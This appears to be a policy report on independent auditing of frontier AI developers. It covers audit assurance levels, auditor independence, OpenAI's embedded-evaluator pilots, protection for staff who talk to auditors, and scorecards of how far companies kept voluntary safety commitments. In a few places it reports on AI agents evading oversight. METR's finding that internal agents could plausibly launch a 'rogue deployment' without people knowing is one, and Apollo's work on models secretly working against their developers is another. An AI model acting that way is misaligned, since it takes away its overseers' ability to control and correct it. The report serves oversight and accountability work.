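| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internal model data, sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; a company's selective use of favourable tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
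| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; sabotaged monitoring equipment or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

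At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-4, they assume that a rich and determined company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues developed AAL-4 partly with arms control in mind, since the United States and China might need this much certainty to rely on an agreement about AI.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they published in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level in current practice. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. With large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

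The best assessments of late 2026 fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and no developer is close to AAL-3. Some outside assessors now read internal records, interview staff and stay for months, as AAL-2 requires. But each assessment covers only a small part of one company, and the company still chooses most of what the assessors see.

A narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but not examine an internal research model that has far wider permissions and is not well controlled. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when readers take a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. Combining safe parts can create a similar problem, since a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it works as an agent with many tools. An audit report should therefore state its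 level and list the models, teams and computers that it did not cover.

### Who controls the auditor

Financial auditing has dealt with these problems for much longer. The law requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish audited accounts. In the United States, a committee of the board hires the auditor, and a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work. Congress created that body after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor turned out to have approved misleading accounts. Even a mature system can miss fraud, as auditors did for years at the German payments company Wirecard before it collapsed in 2020.

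Few laws require AI developers to have outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, according to Charnock and colleagues. Elsewhere, a developer can usually choose whether to have an audit, who does it and on what terms.

An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing rules often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income as a threat to independence. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few developers. A firm that worked only for the accord's six signatories and earned equal fees from them would get about 17% of its income from each. Instead of hiring auditors directly, the six companies could pay into a common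 fund and have an outside body assign the auditors.

METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment for its risk assessments. But its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and model use. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw both, so refusing payment reduces METR's dependence on the companies but doesn't end it.

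*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. A company knows its own systems best, so its list is a reasonable starting point for deciding what an audit should cover. But the company shouldn't have the final say, because it may overlook a weakness or prefer that nobody look at it.

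Charnock and colleagues suggest a better rule, under which evaluators would get any additional information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. This would be radical transparency towards evaluators only. If the reason is poor, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records.

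Before an auditor publishes its report, the developer should be able to correct factual errors and remove dangerous details or real trade secrets. It shouldn't be able to remove findings because they are embarrassing, and the auditor should say whether the deletions affected the conclusions. OpenAI's principles also ask for time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days for this.

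Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause, which could protect developers by letting them withdraw from an assessment before the evaluator publishes anything. This would be harmful because companies would have the most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst, and the published audits would make the industry look safer than it is. If a developer insists on such a clause, it should at least announce each assessment at the start, so that outsiders can tell when a report is missing.

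Because developers change their models and filters so often, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Until that is feasible, each report should specify which changes would invalidate it.

Outside auditors would need legal protection. Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to behave like attackers, which can break the developer's terms of use. The developer might close their accounts or sue. An auditor could also be sued if a harsh report caused the developer's share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbor" to protect testers who act in good faith, report flaws responsibly and don't misuse what they find. They warn against complete immunity, which might leave nobody liable if a careless audit contributed to harm.

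Developers can provide most of this without a law. A company can publish the tests it permits, open a channel for reporting flaws and promise not to retaliate against people who follow the rules. A voluntary agreement could easily include this promise, and outsiders could check whether the company had made it.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published a single assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how the companies used them. METR used this access to study what the models could do, whether they behaved as their developers intended and how well the companies monitored them.

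METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. It did not conclude that any had done so. The public could not have learned about this risk from the companies' released products, because the finding concerned internal models and monitoring.

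METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, and it may be. But some of its evidence came from answers that the companies' lawyers had vetted, as *Total research transparency would be nice* recounted. On those points, readers got official statements rather than inspection findings. In this respect the report resembles an AAL-1 audit, even though METR's access to internal models went further than most.

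### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Apollo Research is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor training.

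The terms vary, and the table compares those of two of the pilots with Charnock and colleagues' recommendations. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Recommended | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
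| Length | Continuous | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| Access | The same as staff who do similar work | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Redaction | Only for sensitive information, never to hide a bad finding | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
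| Public reports | Detailed, at least quarterly | One, covering released models only | Two, including questions Apollo couldn't assess |

These pilots improve significantly on sending queries from outside. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and Apollo can publicly explain its working conditions. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take complaints to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

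They still fall well short of an employee's access, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

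Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about it. This restriction is more damaging than the short length of the pilot. The board's safety committee will get the complete findings and has the authority to act on them, but the public will learn nothing about a kind of model it has no other way to observe.

The four also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

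According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Based on the reported wording, it probably does fulfil them. But the accord requires little, since a company can satisfy it while falling short of its own chief executive's promise.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the start of the pilots, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR reported that Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

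The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

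The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that what OpenAI said about the dismissals may have discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also feared that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

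The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee could break a rule on confidential information while doing what the job seemed to require. An independent person with access to the messages and the policies could resolve much of the dispute. Even if OpenAI acted properly, other employees now know that a colleague who dealt with outside investigators lost his job in a dispute over confidential information, and some will probably say less to the next auditor.

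### Protection for staff who talk to auditors

Employees know which tests colleagues abandoned, which warnings managers ignored and which written rules nobody follows. To tell an auditor, they need several protections that a developer could put in writing before the audit begins:

- *Permission in advance.* Staff should know which subjects they may discuss, so that an honest answer can't later count as a leak.
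- *Private conversations.* Auditors should be able to speak to anyone with relevant knowledge, without a manager present and without reporting who said what.
- *An independent decision.* If the company suspects that someone disclosed too much, a person outside that employee's chain of command should judge the case.
- *A remedy.* An employee who suffers retaliation should be able to get their job back or receive compensation.

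OpenAI's pilots offer only part of this. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an unlisted engineer with a complaint about a manager would have to expect OpenAI to find out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over whether uncomfortable testimony is published. The rule is more acceptable because Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

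Company policies often treat government officials differently from other outsiders. A staff policy OpenAI has published lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. OpenAI also says that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and California's attorney general, and prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns. An auditor is a third party rather than a government agency, so whether an employee can safely share information with one depends on what the company has authorised.

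Whistleblower laws mostly make the same distinction. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The act protects them if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It doesn't mention private auditors, and it doesn't cover contractors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

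Other American laws have similar limits. California protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to a public body or a manager. Federal rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC. Federal trade secrets law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation. None of these clearly helps an engineer who tells METR about a weak monitoring system that breaks no law.

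The EU's Whistleblower Directive is more useful here. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also lets a company appoint a third party to receive internal reports. A developer could name its auditor as that third party, and the law would then protect people who report suspected breaches to the auditor.

Until American law does the same, a contract is the best substitute. In the audit agreement, the company could promise not to punish anyone for giving truthful information to the auditor, and the agreement could state that employees may enforce that promise themselves. Otherwise, the auditor might be the only one with the right to sue if the company broke its promise. Publishing the company's whistleblowing policy would also help. An undated review by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, found that OpenAI and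 Anthropic had published their policies but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not, although this may have changed.

### Leaks, cost and the shortage of auditors

**Leaks.** Developers worry that outsiders will take valuable secrets. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on site, because remote testing often means sending access credentials over the internet, where thieves may steal them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that auditors use company computers, leave their notes for inspection and accept a period in which they can't work for a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An auditor bound by such a rule might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs at any time.

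Precautions can't erase what evaluators remember, and they can weaken an audit. Keeping evaluators away from unrelated teams stops them from overhearing trade secrets, but they may also miss problems they hadn't thought to ask about. A sensible compromise is to let a few people see almost everything but restrict what they may take away.

Developers also fear that an audit will create evidence for lawsuits. This fear is realistic, since a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement can require auditors to warn the developer of such demands where the law allows. But it shouldn't protect the developer from the findings, because a developer that knows of a danger and ignores it ought to face consequences.

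Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $5 million annual audit would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earned $10 billion a year. Incidents can be much more expensive. As Charnock and colleagues note, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Audits are harder for a small developer to afford, and a careful company that pays for them may be at a disadvantage against a careless one that doesn't. That disadvantage is a good reason to require audits of every frontier developer, with the level of assurance depending on the risk.

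The shortage of auditors is the hardest objection to answer. Apollo is sending six people to examine one set of questions at one company. If each of the accord's six signatories hosted four teams of that size all year, they would need 144 full-time evaluators in total. A large accounting firm employs far more people than that, but few organisations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect those that can will have to take staff away from research and other evaluations.

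Many of the best candidates for auditor have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let recent employees of developers work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. They also propose professional qualifications, paid audit work for university researchers, and partnerships between accounting firms and AI specialists. AI agents can read logs much faster than people, but METR has encountered mistakes in their work, which suggests that auditors will still have to check it.

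Training enough auditors will probably take several years. In the meantime, auditors should concentrate on the most capable models and on what outsiders can't see at all, particularly internal models and the systems that monitor them. Shallow audits of every product would occupy the same few auditors and might give the public unwarranted confidence.

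## How far earlier voluntary promises were kept

Audits with real access are still rare, so most evidence on whether companies kept past promises comes from researchers who compared the promises with public documents. Companies usually kept promises that were cheap to carry out and publicly visible, but they left far less evidence of work that was expensive or not visible to the public.

### The 2023 White House commitments

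In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The text set no deadlines and named nobody to check the results.

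Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording of the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

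The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
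| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% or 17% |

The top score, for marking AI-generated images and audio, is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models received full credit. The eight companies that did make them averaged about 84%, which is still the highest score for any commitment. Leaving out the four questions on marking would lower the overall average from 53% to 47%.

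Protecting model weights has two scores because the paper's table gives Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks, while its text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. Weight protection ranks last with either score. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but at least one company earned a point on each of the three security questions, so some disclosure is possible.

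Scores also varied widely within a single commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and 15 described uses they considered inappropriate, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. A company has much more commercial reason to advertise its model's abilities than to publish tests that might put customers off.

Every company had joined a forum on safety standards through a consortium run by a US government agency, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. They did so under agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

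The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories also averaged more than the eight that joined in September, 69% compared with 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, a high score may show that a company promised what it was already doing.

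### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies signed there, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

| When the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
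| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| 1 to 10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, and xAI (a draft) |
| By the end of March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Not by November 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

The deadline influenced some companies, since six published their frameworks in the ten days before it, but it had little effect afterwards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted 12 companies with a framework in May 2025. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had none.

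At least one of the eight, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index, a regular scorecard by a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, also urges Mistral to publish a full framework.

xAI's draft met the deadline only in form. It applied to unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The company missed that date and published the final version in August 2025.

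Even the complete frameworks committed companies to little that outsiders could test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored low, which Stelling and colleagues allow may be natural in such a young field. But they also found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

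In the most demanding Seoul promise, signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as a model approaches such a limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. They have a point, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but this was already true when they signed in 2024.

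### Late and missing system cards

A system card is most useful when it appears with the model, before people start to rely on it. In 2025, three leading developers released products without one.

| Product | Release | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research tool | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | The card came out as OpenAI extended access to cheaper plans |
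| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None in detail; an adviser said xAI had run tests for dangerous capabilities |

Google told TechCrunch that it would publish a model card once Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally available. This is a weak excuse, since the public could already use the model and its risks did not depend on whether Google called it generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

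OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 fits the 2023 text better. Wang and colleagues explain that the first signatories' commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, and stronger models than GPT-4.1 were already available. But the developer decides which of its models count. To check OpenAI's judgement, a reader would have wanted the test results that a system card contains.

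xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, so its six-week delay broke with industry custom more clearly than with any specific promise. The delay still mattered, because users had no means of checking the adviser's assurance during those weeks. In California, SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a similar delay there could break the law.

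### The AI Safety Index

The latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies. Seven experts graded them in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' survey answers. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the published grades are averages of the experts' grades.

No company in the 2026 AI Safety Index did better than a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The article's table draws on the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.

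| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

Companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which covers their plans to keep control of AI that could threaten human survival. This matches the 2023 results, in which companies found it easier to describe their work than to show that they had made something safer.

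Unlike the White House study, the index grades companies against its experts' own standards of good practice, so a company can fail without breaking any promise, or get a decent grade after abandoning one. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

### Principles across the wider technology industry

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on their social impact, looked beyond frontier developers. Its undated article *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers 200 technology companies, including chip makers, telecoms operators and consumer platforms.

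| What the company had made public | Companies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Principles for the ethical use of AI | 77 |
| Respect for human rights within those principles | 41 |
| A commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| How it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment | 0 |

More than three times as many companies published principles about AI as explained how they governed it. A human rights impact assessment examines whom a system might harm and how. The closest example the World Benchmarking Alliance found was an assessment Microsoft commissioned of technology it licensed to law enforcement agencies.

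Progress has also slowed. Nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Fewer companies were left without principles, but that explains only a small part of the fall. If the alliance assessed the same 200 companies each year and none withdrew its principles, about one in eight of the companies without principles published them in 2024 and only one in 15 in 2025. Oracle, Spotify, TSMC and Uber were among those that still had none.

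### What public evidence can prove

A zero in the White House study means that the researchers did not find enough evidence. The company may have done nothing, done the work privately, or published the evidence somewhere obscure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Nvidia's zero for protecting its model weights therefore doesn't show that it left them unprotected.

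Points can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected. They gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. A published policy has the same weakness, since it shows what a company told its staff to do, not whether they did it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges such a gap between internal policies and practice.

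The 53% average could therefore be too low or too high an estimate of how many promises companies kept. It more reliably measures how much they were willing to disclose.

Vague wording adds further uncertainty. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, mainly because the commitments were ambiguous or it was unclear how they applied to a particular company. Companies' own claims didn't settle such questions. Salesforce, for instance, cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

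### What the kept promises had in common

Five features might make a voluntary promise more likely to be kept: a named deliverable, a date, a public product, a low cost and an outsider who tracks whether it is kept. The table tests the first four against promises from 2023 and 2024. The cost ratings are rough judgements.

| Promise | Named deliverable | Date | Public product | Low cost | Companies with public evidence |
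|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly | 12 of 20 |
| Report safety evaluations | Yes | No | Yes | No | 5 of 16 |
| Share risk information with governments | No | No | No | No | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Yes | No | No | No | 1 of 16 (2 with Palantir) |
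| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 of 16 |

Low cost fits the data well but doesn't fully explain which promises companies kept. Supporting public understanding of AI is cheap for a large company, yet none of the 16 companies earned the point for it. That promise didn't specify a deliverable, so a company could not easily tell what would satisfy it. The two promises that every company kept were cheap and specific.

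Companies kept those two promises even though neither set a date. The Seoul deadline did not ensure that every company published. It mostly seems to have led companies that were willing to publish anyway to do so sooner.

The data aren't a fair test of whether a *public product* helps companies keep a promise. The White House study counted only public evidence, so promises that produced documents were bound to score better than promises companies could keep in private. A public product does make a promise easier to score, which is a separate advantage.

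There is even less evidence about the effect of outside scoring. Nobody scored the 2023 promises systematically until after the companies had acted, so the scoring can't have influenced what they did. The AI Safety Index has led companies to disclose more information. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered its survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition. In the next edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so a public ranking doesn't reliably improve a company's conduct.

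The pattern is based on a few promises, and it also depends on which companies made them. Five of the six companies behind the 2026 White House accord also signed the 2023 commitments; the sixth, xAI, did not. Those five averaged 71%, well above the average for all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments.

### Which of the 2026 clauses outsiders can score

The White House has published its own wording for the accord's deadlines, which differs in several ways from the first press reports. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor", a firmer commitment than forming an evaluation partnership. But they only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists a fifth item,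 a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, which each company must announce by 31 December.

| Clause | Named deliverable | Date | Public product | Low cost | Can outsiders score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: announce a roadmap for controls | Yes | 31 December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House: hire an external auditor | Yes | 31 December 2026 | Not required | Yes | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
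| White House: form an internal team | Yes | 31 December 2026 | Not required | Yes | Only from the company's word |
| White House: have minimum internal standards | Partly | 31 January 2027 | Not required | Unclear | Only if the company publishes them |
| White House: board committee meets | Yes | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Not required | Yes | Only from the company's word |
| White House: models do not hack other systems | No | None | No | No | Failures only |
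| Dumfries: appeal to a human | Yes | None | Partly | No | Yes, one deployer at a time |
| Dumfries: humans make the gravest decisions | Partly | None | No | No | Only with access to the deployer's records |
| Dumfries: AI "transparent by design" | No | None | No | Unclear | No |
| Dumfries: power "should not be unaccountable" | No | None | No | Unclear | No |

It is much easier to score whether a company has hired an auditor than to score the audit itself. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord's two-page text calls for the auditor to assess whether a company's controls are working, and for the board committee to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. These would be valuable checks, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time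 and wait years for a result.

As with clean test results, months without a known incident can't prove that a company kept its promise about hacking, though a single incident can show that the company broke it. The promise is also expensive to keep. Judging by the 2023 record, companies are much more likely to announce their roadmaps on time than to prevent every break-in.

The right of appeal is the only Dumfries clause that gives an outsider something definite to look for. A researcher could check whether 100 hospitals or insurers that use AI each publish a way to reach a human reviewer, and then try it. This would show whether the route exists, but not whether the reviewer has time to read the case.

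None of the clauses, as reported, names an outside body to track whether companies keep their promises. The White House task force is the obvious candidate for the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force already told AI developers in October to report incidents. In February, it could publish a simple list of which companies met which deadlines.

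By 6 December 2026, none of the White House deadlines had passed, and no company appeared to have reported meeting one. OpenAI's embedded assessments might count towards the item on outside auditors, but the company announced them before the task force set the dates.

A scorer will have 30 results to record in February, five for each of the six companies, but only the six roadmaps have to be public. The companies could therefore meet every deadline and still score as little as 20% under the rule Wang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each item. The accord's report would be due on 29 March 2027.
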